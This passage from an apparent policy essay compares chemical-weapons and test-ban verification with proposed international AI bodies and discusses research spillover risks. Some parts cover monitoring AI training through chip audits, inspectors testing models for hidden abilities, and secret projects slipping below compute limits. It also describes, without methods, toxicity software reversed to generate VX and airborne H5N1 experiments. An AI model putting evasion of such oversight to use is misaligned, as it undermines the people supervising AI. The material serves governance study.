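Novichoks had always been illegal under the Convention's general ban, but the delay meant that no state had to declare them, routine inspections did not cover them, and inspectors had no reference data. The OPCW still confirmed the agent's identity within about a month of being invited to Britain. Borrowed expertise worked well for identifying a poison after someone had used it, but badly for finding out about it beforehand.

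In August 2020, two months after the new listings took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that was not on the list. Germany asked the OPCW for help, and analysis of his samples showed that the agent combined features of several newly listed chemicals. Kelle concludes that lists will always be limited as a way to apply a general ban. The laboratories still recognized the Navalny agent, probably helped by what chemists had learned about related agents since Salisbury.

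### Seven years and out

Most professional staff at the OPCW can stay for at most seven years. The organization calls itself "non-career", and member states like the arrangement because it keeps opening posts to people from more countries. It also brings in chemists with recent experience in industry or national laboratories. But even if everyone stays the full seven years, an average of one-seventh of the staff subject to the limit will leave each year.

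The limit hurt the inspectorate badly in 2023. The OPCW's decision *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2022) had forecast a shortage of experienced inspectors, because 21 team leaders were about to reach their limit and the pandemic had left junior inspectors with few inspections to learn from. The OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024) records that 35 inspectors reached the limit in 2023, including those 21 team leaders.

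The OPCW's main remedy has been to rehire some former inspectors. States first allowed this in 2014 and have renewed the permission four times, although they still call it "an exceptional and interim measure". A former inspector can return for up to three years, and returning inspectors may fill no more than a fifth of inspector posts. Their duties include mentoring and contributing to technical databases, so that their knowledge stays when they leave again.

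Extending this to other staff was harder. In 2023 states accepted that the limit might restrict the secretariat's ability to do its job (OPCW, 2023). They agreed that year to let the Director-General keep up to ten people for up to three extra years, but did not agree to a wider rehiring scheme. Some delegations feared that rehiring would further disadvantage regions that already had few staff, according to the OPCW's *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy* (2023). The OPCW did not agree until March 2025 to let up to 20 former staff at a time return for a second seven-year term (OPCW, 2025). States will review the arrangement in 2027.

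These exceptions will help for a while, but expertise in chemical weapons is becoming scarcer everywhere. The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023. As the people who built, guarded and dismantled such weapons retire, the OPCW will find fewer replacements with direct experience. Longer contracts would slow this loss of expertise, but new staff would still have to learn about the weapons from records, training and small-scale protective research.

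### How the test-ban network works

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans every nuclear explosion. It is still not in force because several of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so, and another, Russia, has withdrawn its ratification. The CTBTO is therefore formally a preparatory commission, though it already runs its monitoring system.

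The test-ban monitoring network is designed to have 321 stations and 16 laboratories, about nine-tenths of which are working. The design includes 170 seismic stations to measure vibrations in the ground, 11 hydroacoustic stations to pick up sound in the oceans and 60 infrasound stations to detect very low-frequency sound in the air. Another 80 stations filter the air for radioactive particles, and some of these also measure radioactive xenon gas. Host countries operate most of the stations and send the data to the International Data Centre in Vienna.

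Software at the data centre works out which signals came from the same event and issues a first list of events in under two hours. Analysts then correct its mistakes and publish a reviewed bulletin. They sort through tens of thousands of events a year, nearly all of them earthquakes. Member states receive both the raw data and the results, and the treaty leaves them to judge whether an event was a nuclear test. Countries with good seismologists can use the raw data to check the secretariat's work independently.

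Telling an explosion from an earthquake is a problem in seismology. An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions and produces strong compression waves, which arrive first. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, which usually produces relatively more of the slower surface waves. Depth also helps to tell them apart, since nobody can dig a test shaft tens of kilometres deep.

Seismic waves cannot show that an explosion was nuclear, so the analysts also need radioactive material. Radioactive xenon is especially useful because it hardly reacts with anything and can seep out through rock. The analysts use weather models to trace the air back to places it could have come from. Factories that make medical isotopes also release xenon, so the analysts compare the proportions of its different isotopes.

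None of this work requires knowing how to build a bomb. The staff need to understand rock, air, sensors and statistics, which universities teach openly. The network detected tests by a country whose bomb designs the CTBTO had never seen.

### North Korea's tests

North Korea carried out six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. The CTBTO's seismic network detected all of them.

| Date | Time (UTC) | Magnitude measured by the CTBTO |
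|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 01:35 | 4.1 |
| 25 May 2009 | 00:54 | 4.5 |
| 12 February 2013 | 02:57 | 4.9 |
| 6 January 2016 | 01:30 | 4.8 |
| 9 September 2016 | 00:30 | 5.1 |
| 3 September 2017 | 03:30 | 6.1 |

The magnitude scale is logarithmic, so North Korea's last test shook the ground about a hundred times as strongly as its first. More than 20 stations detected even the first test, which was small for a nuclear explosion, although the network was far from complete. In 2013, member states received the first automatic estimates little more than an hour after the test, before North Korea announced it.

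Evidence from the air was less dependable. About two weeks after the 2006 test, a station at Yellowknife in northern Canada detected xenon consistent with a release from North Korea. The network found none that it could link to the 2009 test, although it had more xenon detectors by then. In 2013 a station at Takasaki in Japan detected xenon 55 days after the explosion, too late to show whether the bomb had used uranium or plutonium.

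In January 2016 North Korea claimed to have tested a hydrogen bomb. Many outside experts doubted it, because the explosion was about the same size as that of its 2013 test. The CTBTO did not have to determine whether the claim was true, since the treaty bans all nuclear test explosions. An agency that had to identify the type of weapon would have needed bomb designers.

North Korea was a fairly easy case because it tested repeatedly at one site and announced the tests. A government that wanted to hide a test could use a very small bomb or set it off in a large underground cavity, which muffles the shock. The United States tried the cavity method in a Mississippi salt dome in 1966, and the cavity weakened the signal about seventyfold. The CTBTO could never do such an experiment itself, so some of what it knows about evasion comes from the weapons programmes of states that used to test. But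 the result has been public for decades, and seismologists can apply it without learning anything about the bomb.

### Inspections and outside science

If the treaty comes into force, member states will be able to send up to 40 inspectors to search an area of as much as 1,000 square kilometres. The CTBTO has practised such inspections in two large exercises, at the former Soviet test site in Kazakhstan in 2008 and in Jordan in 2014. In Jordan the inspectors spent about five weeks near the Dead Sea looking for evidence of an imaginary test. They had about 150 tonnes of equipment and used 15 of the 17 techniques the treaty allows, including aerial surveys, listening for aftershocks and sampling gas from the soil.

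The CTBTO's work comes closest to weapons knowledge during on-site inspections. Fresh debris from a test can reveal something about the bomb's design, so the inspectors' radiation instruments can display only the substances relevant to the treaty. As with the IAEA, states have deliberately limited what the inspectors can learn.

Outside researchers have worked on the test-ban verification system from the start. An international group of government seismologists began designing a global network in 1976, twenty years before the treaty, and ran three large trials of it. Later, laboratories in Sweden, France, Russia and the United States developed competing xenon detectors and tested them side by side. The CTBTO mostly chose, tested and adapted what others had invented.

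The test-ban organization keeps in touch with outside researchers through large science conferences, held in Vienna every two years since 2011. Researchers can also apply for access to its monitoring data. Many are mainly interested in earthquakes, volcanoes or whales, but their work helps the organization's analysts separate ordinary events from suspicious ones. The OPCW can't offer chemists quite the same access, because the most useful data on nerve agents is also the most dangerous to share.

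| | OPCW | CTBTO |
|---|---|---|
| What must staff recognize? | Any poison that someone might use as a weapon, including new ones | A nuclear explosion anywhere in the world |
| Who does the research? | Mostly national laboratories, many of them military; its own centre works on detection and analysis | National laboratories and universities; the secretariat tests and adapts their methods |
| How do staff turn over? | Most professionals leave within seven years, with limited extensions and rehiring | A similar seven-year limit, with exceptions |
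| How fast does the technology change? | Quickly: chemists create new compounds all the time | Slowly for the signs of an explosion, faster for sensors and software |

The same tenure rule probably does more harm at the OPCW, because an inspector who has dismantled nerve-gas shells is much harder to replace than a seismologist. Universities, earthquake agencies, and mining and oil companies all employ seismologists, so one who leaves Vienna has plenty of possible successors.

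### Artificial intelligence at both organizations

Chemists now use AI to plan how to make molecules and to predict their toxicity, so the OPCW has to deal with AI both as a tool and as a way for others to find new poisons. Its Director-General set up a group of 15 experts, which worked through 2025. In the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the group warned that AI and automated laboratories could reduce the skill and time needed to design or alter a toxic chemical. A remotely operated laboratory that needs fewer people with rare skills would also leave fewer of the signs that inspectors traditionally look for.

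The group recommended software that would read states' declarations and make them searchable, with experts checking the results. It also wanted the secretariat to study chemicals related to known agents, using models that predict toxicity, stability and the patterns that instruments would record. This could help with the difficulty that Novichoks exposed, because if a model can predict those patterns accurately enough for an unlisted agent, the OPCW could look for the agent without first making it. A wrong prediction might lead inspectors to miss a poison or suspect a harmless chemical, so somebody would still have to check the models against real measurements. The group suggested involving the designated laboratories.

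Outside teams are already doing some of the research. *Enhance OPCW's ability to detect and respond* (2025), a repost of OPCW news, lists the four teams chosen for an AI research challenge that the EU and Britain funded: the University of Alberta, the Dutch research organization TNO, South Korea's Military Academy and Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The expert group also urged the OPCW to hire data scientists and software engineers so it could be "an informed user and evaluator" of AI. Under the usual rules, these specialists would have to leave within seven years. The group did not propose that the OPCW develop the most advanced general AI models itself.

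The CTBTO started earlier with a narrower problem. Its automatic software missed real events and reported false ones by combining unrelated signals, which created a lot of extra work for analysts. The organization made data mining a theme of its 2009 science conference. Nimar Arora, Stuart Russell and Erik Sudderth, computer scientists outside the secretariat, then developed NET-VISA, a program that calculates which set of events best explains all the station data, including the fact that some stations detected nothing. In tests it found events that the existing software and even the analysts had missed. Analysts have used it since 2018 to look for events that the older software misses. At more recent conferences, researchers have presented machine-learning methods for detecting and classifying faint signals.

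NET-VISA was a good problem to give to outsiders because the CTBTO had years of recordings, along with the analysts' corrected bulletins to check results against, and could share both without helping anyone build a bomb. The OPCW can share far less, and there are no past measurements to test a model against when nobody has yet made the poison.

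## Proposals for an international AI body with its own research

No international organization builds frontier AI models, but since 2023 researchers have proposed several that would at least study them. The proposals range from a panel that reads published science to a laboratory with the sole legal right to develop the most advanced systems. Two papers cover most of that range. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) described four bodies that could work separately or together. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed the laboratory with exclusive development rights.

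Allan Dafoe, one of Ho's co-authors, had studied the Baruch Plan with Waqar Zaidi, and the 2023 paper cites the Atomic Development Authority as a precedent for a body that would hold advanced AI and share it. Ho and colleagues assign compliance monitoring to a separate organization, and the 1946 claim that inspectors must also be researchers plays almost no part in their argument. Most later designs also separate research from monitoring, so their proponents usually justify the research on other grounds, such as safety or fair access.

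### A panel that assesses published science

The Commission on Frontier AI, the first of Ho and colleagues' four bodies, would bring experts together to assess the evidence on AI's benefits and risks, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for the climate. It might also hold conferences and publish research agendas to encourage others to study neglected questions. It would have no laboratory and would need no compute or access to secret models. It would help oversight only indirectly, because governments that agree about a danger may act on it sooner.

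Ho and colleagues doubted that an international AI panel would have enough research to review. The most recent IPCC assessment drew on 14,000 scientific papers, while research on the risks of advanced AI was scarce. They also feared that governments would politicize the panel's work, and that members from every region might struggle to reach meaningful consensus.

The UN has since created a panel of this kind, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. According to the United Nations, the General Assembly founded it by consensus on 26 August 2025. Its 40 members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organizations, and they must report every year. They serve from February 2026 to February 2029, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study*, from UNRIC, the UN's information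 centre in Brussels, says the panel will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes the panel's mandate as "policy-relevant" but not "policy-prescriptive", a formula that Ho and colleagues had suggested borrowing from the IPCC. The report covers seven areas, from AI science to human rights and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel warned that by the time the evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the panel and was one of Ho's co-authors, said that AI was "outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt".

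Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such panels lose authority if they please governments too much or ignore political realities. But even a perfectly balanced panel will know little about companies' unreleased models if its members rely on published science. The OPCW's scientific advisers had the same difficulty with Novichoks.

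### An inspectorate that tests models

The second body Ho and colleagues proposed, an Advanced AI Governance Organization, would set safety standards, help countries apply them and possibly check that they did. The checks could range from collecting countries' own reports to inspecting large data centres. Because international standard-setting tends to be slow, they suggested that the organization work with faster-moving expert bodies and draw on their expertise.

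Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, described an inspectorate in more detail and called it the International AI Agency. It would build on national rules, under which a company would notify its regulator before a very large training run and make a case that the run was acceptably safe. Independent testers would then examine the model during and after training. The agency would turn the national rules into common standards and check that countries and companies kept to them. Like the IAEA, it would also promote the technology and help poorer countries use it.

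Most of the agency's research would be on testing, especially dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether a model can do something seriously harmful, such as help build a weapon. Belfield expected this work to grow out of the AI safety institutes that several governments had set up. Each institute could specialise, with one studying how models work internally and another testing whether they help people make biological weapons. Companies would give the testers controlled access to their models and perhaps to the weights. The agency would therefore get nearly all its expertise from other organisations.

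One of the monitoring methods Belfield discusses requires little knowledge of AI. An auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. If a chip does not return a solution in time, it may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing. Later, inspectors might visit data centres to check the chips for tampering.

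Countries would join to get chips. Under a separate agreement, only countries whose rules the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. Belfield argues that chips are a better bottleneck than nuclear equipment. Each of the goods on the main nuclear export control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies.

Critics have made three main objections to the comparison with the IAEA, and Belfield answers each. The first is that governments agreed about the nuclear danger in 1957 but don't agree about the danger of AI. Belfield replies that many governments already see frontier AI as a security problem, and that testing will provide better evidence about how serious it is. This reply is reasonable, but it assumes that governments will trust the results of each other's tests before they have agreed on an agency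 to run them.

Another objection is that AI is intangible software, while uranium is a physical material. Belfield answers that training is very physical, since by 2030 a frontier run could need tens of millions of chips and as much electricity as a city of a million people. This is a good answer for training but a weaker one afterwards, because a trained model, unlike uranium, is a file that a thief can copy. Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy raised a similar point in Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* in October 2026, where he thought an AI version of the IAEA unlikely because the spread of the technology is so hard to control. Belfield accepts that the scheme would make much less sense if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, removed the need for huge data centres.

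Some critics also say that the IAEA has failed. Belfield replies that most assessments find it remarkably successful. Its record in Iraq and Iran is more mixed, but most of the problems there arose because it lacked access and information. An AI agency would need to secure both in its founding treaty.

Some proposals are lighter. Belfield discusses a proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues for an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies, much as the international aviation body checks national regulators. National regulators would do most of the testing, and the international staff would need more expertise in regulation than in machine learning. A French government commission recommended a World AI Organization to set binding standards for AI systems and their audits.

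### A joint laboratory for safety research

Ho and colleagues' AI Safety Project would be the first of these bodies to have a large laboratory. It would employ leading researchers and engineers, own a lot of compute, and get advanced models through agreements with the companies that made them. Its staff would study how to make AI reliable and hard to misuse, including how to test models for dangerous abilities. The project is modeled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and ITER, an international fusion experiment in France.

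The project's main purpose is to do more safety research than companies do, since everybody benefits from such research and each company has an incentive to leave it to others. The project would not inspect anyone, but an inspectorate could use its tests, and Ho and colleagues suggest that the project could also work with the expert commission. The laboratory would resemble the OPCW's research centre on a much larger scale.

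Ho and colleagues saw two serious problems. The project might draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they can see how new models are made and where safety work is needed. They suggested joint appointments as a partial remedy. Companies might also refuse to give researchers access to their models, because a researcher with a model's weights could steal them and one with less access might still learn how to copy the model.

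How much access to models the laboratory needs depends on the research. Staff could develop many tests by sending questions to a model over the internet, without holding its weights. Research on a model's internal workings requires the weights, but Ho and colleagues think it may not require the newest model. If they are right, the laboratory could do useful work while some way behind the frontier. Before inspectors relied on its methods, the laboratory would still need to try them on new models, because a test that works on last year's model may miss something this year's model can do.

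### Joint projects to build frontier models

The last of Ho and colleagues' bodies, the Frontier AI Collaborative, would acquire or develop advanced AI and give its members access to it. They thought it might do this by funding companies or buying access from them. They presented it mainly as a way to spread the benefits of AI, but they also argued, in terms close to the 1946 argument, that having powerful models of its own would give the Collaborative's experts a head start in studying threats from other people's models. It could also use its models to repair security flaws and monitor compliance with AI rules. They were unsure whether it could have systems strong enough for this without spreading dangerous technology to its members.

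Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and the large Western AI companies to train frontier models. The partnership might eventually build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across nearly all mental tasks. Allies would share the cost, which Belfield expects to outgrow the budgets of almost all companies. They would also contribute what the United States lacks, such as Taiwan's chip factories and Dutch chip-making machines. The partners would start with a pilot project, expand it if it went well, absorb the remaining Western projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries.

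People often call this idea a "CERN for AI", but Belfield considers CERN a poor model. Through CERN, countries pool money for equipment that none could afford alone, and rivals can share the work safely because it has little military use. A frontier AI model, however, could be a major strategic asset and a target for spies. Belfield rejects a joint American and Chinese project as neither feasible nor desirable, and prefers the F-35 fighter as a comparison. The United States led that programme, allies paid for different levels of involvement, and a private company built the aircraft. Belfield admits that the F-35 is notorious for running late and over budget.

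Belfield argues for the partnership by ranking it against a private project and a purely national one on seven criteria. It comes first on legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace and preventing misuse, second to a national project on security, and last on feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgements, and the ones about race and peace seem optimistic. China would be outside the project and might see little difference between an American programme and one that America's allies had joined.

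The European plans are more modest. In January 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published a blueprint for a European CERN for AI, which would have its own researchers and compute and work on trustworthy general-purpose AI. The next month Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced €20 billion for "AI gigafactories", large computing centres where European scientists and companies could train very large models. The Commission compared these to a CERN for AI. The gigafactories would let more Europeans do frontier work, but would not give anyone the right to inspect laboratories in the United States or China.

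### A single lawful developer

Hausenloy and colleagues would allow only one organization, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), to develop advanced AI. Everyone else could still build narrow systems, such as programs that read medical scans or detect fraud. Member countries would require their cloud-computing companies to block any training run above a set size, with a suggested limit of 10^24 arithmetic operations. That is about a twentieth of what Belfield estimates for GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023. Members would also track advanced chips and restrict exports to countries that stayed out.

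MAGIC's staff would start with models of about GPT-4's ability and look for designs whose limits they could understand and prove, rather than try to build the most powerful models quickly. They would move on to more capable systems only if this worked. If they could not show that a design was safe, they would stop and wait for new ideas. Hausenloy and colleagues expected the world's best researchers to come for the resources and the reputation, because no other lawful laboratory would do this work.

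Hausenloy and colleagues' main argument about oversight is that a system might improve rapidly during training, so testing it after a company has built it, as other proposals recommend, could come too late. They think supervisors would have to watch the training itself and be able to stop it, and that this is possible only if all such work happens in one place. Belfield agrees that testing should start during training, but would let companies keep training models under a regulator. The two positions differ mostly over how fast a model could become dangerous and whether an outside inspector could react in time.

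MAGIC resembles the Atomic Development Authority more closely than the other designs do, but the authority's scientists would also have been its inspectors. Under MAGIC, member countries would verify each other's compliance with the ban, and Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that a separate auditing body could complement the laboratory. These inspectors could use the laboratory's knowledge to catch cheats only if the laboratory shared it with them, which its secrecy rules would make difficult. Staff would work in separate compartments, sign strict confidentiality agreements and face prison for leaks. Reviewers would vet research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries.

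Oppenheimer, by contrast, had wanted the atomic authority to be completely open. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that several independent research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one closed institution. As a compromise, they suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories, which would be harder to secure than a single institution. They do not address how governments could be persuaded to accept the ban, and they leave the legal details of enforcing it to others.

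### Agreements to stop advanced development

An international body could also keep companies from getting ahead of it by halting frontier AI research everywhere, including its own. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty to do this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They define superintelligence broadly as AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. They expect it to cause human extinction if anyone builds it before knowing how to give it safe goals, and they think a halt might have to last for decades.

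The treaty's main limits depend on how many operations a training run uses:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Over 10^24 operations | Banned, apart from exceptions for activities judged safe |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Allowed with advance approval, monitoring and approved techniques |
| Under 10^22 | Allowed without approval |

For a run in the middle band, the developer would report all its code and training data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about two years at full speed to reach the upper limit.

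A Coalition Technical Body would run the system, with divisions for tracking chips, verifying their use, controlling research and reviewing technical questions. It could demand copies of a model from different points in its training and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. An Executive Council would oversee the body, and its only members at first would be the United States and China, each with a veto. Both countries would continue their own intelligence work, because Scher and colleagues do not expect either to trust the technical body completely.

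The treaty would also ban some research, which Scher and colleagues regret but consider unavoidable. They cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 operations today would need only 10^22 in a little over four years, few enough to avoid monitoring altogether. A single new idea can also bring years of progress at once. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

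*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a follow-up from the same institute, lists 28 ways to check such a ban. The verifiers it describes might be a technical body with staff from some of the member countries, but the paper leaves the body's design open as a political question.

The technical body would have to keep a list of approved training techniques, which raises the 1946 problem of where to draw the line between safe and dangerous work. If someone proposes a new technique, the staff must decide whether it could lead towards superintelligence, and the ban may prevent anyone from testing this. The consultants of 1946 would have given that experimental work to the authority. Scher and colleagues rely more on caution. They would forbid any technique not on the list in monitored runs, and the head of the technical body could change the limits immediately, for up to thirty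 days, if a delay would be dangerous. The body could also allow larger runs for safety evaluations, which would permit a limited amount of supervised frontier work.

The restrictions would end only after safety researchers had a record of success over many years. One condition might be a development project under worldwide monitoring. A halt could therefore end in something like MAGIC, but after decades of safety research.

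### Which designs would have the atomic authority's monopoly

A legal monopoly would have kept the 1946 authority ahead in weapons research with very little effort. Few of the AI designs include one.

| Design | Who else could lawfully build frontier models? | What its staff would have to keep up with |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | Companies and governments | Published research |
| Inspectorate with testing | Companies, if they follow the rules | Each new model, and ways to hide its abilities |
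| Joint safety laboratory | Companies | Models close to the frontier |
| Joint Western project | Other Western companies until they join, and China | The best models of all its rivals |
| MAGIC | Nobody | Secret projects |
| Treaty to halt development | Nobody | Secret projects and slow progress below the limits |

Keeping pace would be hardest for the joint Western project, because it would have to build better models than its competitors. Inspectors would have an easier job if companies had to give them each new model, because they would only need to be able to test it. The right of access matters so much in Belfield's agency because, if companies could refuse, inspectors would have to guess what the companies have or build something similar themselves.

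MAGIC's monopoly would also be less secure than the authority's. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that the safer designs they have in mind could not compete with today's methods run with more computing power. A secret project that ignored safety could therefore overtake MAGIC quite quickly if it had enough chips. MAGIC's research would do little to prevent this, so its lead would depend on those monitoring the chips.

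Inspectors under the 1946 plan could monitor uranium, a fairly stable target, whereas a violator of an AI ban needs fewer chips each year as methods improve. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the limit on computing power over time, while Scher and colleagues would try to stop the methods from improving. Under either proposal, someone at the control body would have to know how efficient the best methods had become, which is much narrower frontier knowledge than knowing how to build the best model.

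The 1946 plan also offered inspectors interesting civil work. MAGIC and the safety laboratory could do the same, and Belfield's agency could to some extent. The body proposed in the treaty to halt development would have the least to offer, because much of its job would be to stop research that its own experts might have liked to do. The 1946 consultants would probably have expected this body to have the most trouble finding good staff.

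### What governments had set up by late 2026

Governments have gone furthest with the designs that need the least research. Besides the UN panel, they now have the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), new co-chairs were planning the second meeting in November. The dialogue is a place for governments to talk and has no inspectors.

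The national safety institutes most closely resemble Belfield's agency. In 2024 the European Union and ten countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and France, agreed to form an international network of these institutes. The American and British institutes also agreed to exchange staff and carry out at least one joint test. The institutes have technical staff and test real models, but they belong to their governments. The network lets them cooperate but has no power over companies or countries.

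Political interest has grown much faster than the institutions. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the UN General Assembly's main annual meeting in 2026, up from three in 2017. Just before that meeting, a candidate to lead the UN called for AI rules like those for nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). In a *Statement* (2026) that September, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, welcomed the leaders' calls for restraint but wanted practical solutions.

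On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told a summit in Barbados that countries should agree on a framework for managing AI risks by the following year. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that he wanted credible, independent oversight to support it. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) adds that he wanted the framework to include all countries and keep humanity in control of the technology. His description would fit either an inspectorate or a much weaker body that only reviewed reports from governments.

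The United States has meanwhile relied more on the companies. In September 2026 President Trump brought together technology executives, who signed an agreement that The Brussels Times describes as mainly about self-regulation. Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX are calling for a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to go ahead at full speed.

OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, went further at the end of November. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want AI companies to agree on limits to superintelligence and to have safeguards ready before each step up. If all the leading companies accepted such limits, a control body would have to keep up with slower advances. It would still need a way to detect when a company had taken the next step without disclosing it.

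## The danger that a control body's research advances or spreads what it controls

Some of these proposals would give an international body a laboratory, which the consultants of 1946 thought a control body needed. Critics see the laboratory as a danger because a body meant to limit a technology would be paying talented people to learn more about it.

They argue that learning to detect a weapon and learning to make one are partly the same task, so research meant for control can make the technology more powerful. Results can also spread through theft, publication or staff who go home. A respected international programme can make dangerous work look acceptable, or alarm an excluded rival into working faster. The benefits are less certain, since the IAEA and the test-ban organization do most of their work with outside expertise. Mistakes are also hard to correct because nobody can take back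 a discovery once it has spread, whereas inspectors who miss a violation one year may catch it the next.

### Safety research that made AI more useful

The best-documented AI example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and training then adjusts the first model to produce answers that score well. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the method in 2017, partly as safety work, because it can teach an AI system goals that people recognize but can't write down. OpenAI later applied it to language models and in 2022 reported using it to train them to follow instructions. Its testers preferred a small model's answers after this training to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large. OpenAI also used the method for ChatGPT, which it released that November.

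This is capability spillover, in which research meant to make a technology safer or easier to control also makes it more capable. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) calls such gains "capabilities externalities" and gives truthfulness research as another example, since making models more truthful can also make them more capable. It recommends that safety researchers report how their work affects both safety and capabilities.

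The safety benefit of RLHF may not last as long as its commercial benefit. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that companies want the method whether or not they worry about catastrophes, because it makes models more helpful and less likely to insult people. But RLHF may stop working on systems far more capable than humans.

It is harder to say how much RLHF sped up AI. Companies badly wanted models that followed instructions and would probably have found some way to get them. Paul Christiano, who led much of the early research, has argued that RLHF made only a modest difference to the pace.

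Spillover from a control body's research would likewise matter little while large companies were racing ahead. It would matter much more under a ban that gave the body a monopoly on frontier work, because its laboratory might then be the main source of new methods. If its staff found a way to train a safe model with half the computing power, a secret project could use the same method to train a dangerous one, perhaps while staying below the limits that inspectors enforced.

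### Tests that produce dangerous knowledge

A body that never trained a model would still learn dangerous things by testing other developers' models. To find out whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent, evaluators need difficult questions, correct answers and a good idea of which steps beginners fail at. Anyone who stole that material would have part of a guide to making the agent.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) points out two further problems. Evaluators try to draw out a model's best performance, and their techniques can also improve the model for other purposes. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" helps in testing and also improves results on many ordinary tasks. A test for a dangerous ability also lets anyone who wants that ability track their progress.

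A test can create a hazard with little effort, as an example from chemistry shows. Researchers at a small American drug company had software that designed new medicines and penalized toxic ones. For a Swiss conference on chemical weapons, they reversed the penalty to see what would happen. In less than six hours, the software generated 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and new compounds that it predicted would be even more poisonous. Ho and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that AI can already invent dangerous chemicals. Nobody made the new compounds, and some might not have worked, but the researchers had to keep the list secret.

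### Making a virus more dangerous to prepare for it

Biologists have argued about this kind of research for longer than AI researchers have. The bird flu virus H5N1 has killed about half the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads from person to person. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin each produced a form that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Fouchier's team changed a few of the virus's genes and then passed it from ferret to ferret until it adapted. In both cases, a handful of mutations accounted for most of the virus's new ability to spread through the air.

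Supporters said that health officials could now watch for these mutations in wild birds and prepare vaccines. Critics replied that the same mutations might behave differently in another strain, and that officials collected too few samples to give much warning. They also feared that someone might copy the experiment or that the virus might escape.

In December 2011, a US advisory board asked the journals to leave out the methods. It reversed its recommendation the following March, by twelve votes to six in Fouchier's case, and both papers appeared in full. The Dutch government had made Fouchier apply for an export licence before sending his paper to an American journal, treating it like weapons equipment.

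The two sides' estimates of the risk were far apart. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier calculated that his laboratory would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. The two sides made different assumptions about how often laboratory staff get infected and whether precautions would stop them from infecting others, and too few accidents had happened to show whose assumptions were right.

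The US government stopped funding much of this work in October 2014, after safety failures at its own laboratories, and allowed it again in 2017 with case-by-case review. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new suspension of the most dangerous experiments until officials wrote a stricter policy.

Fouchier and Kawaoka had good intentions, expert staff and secure laboratories, yet other scientists could not agree whether their work had made people safer. A control body that created threats in order to study them would have to make the same judgement repeatedly, often about risks that nobody has measured.

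### What disclosure might have cost in 1946

The *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* of 1946 admitted that its plan would spread some knowledge of the bomb. It said that even theory would help a rival drop approaches that didn't work, settle parts of the design sooner and carry out several steps at once. According to the report, this might save no significant time or "a year or so", depending on what the rival already knew. The report concluded that any workable system of international control would carry this risk.

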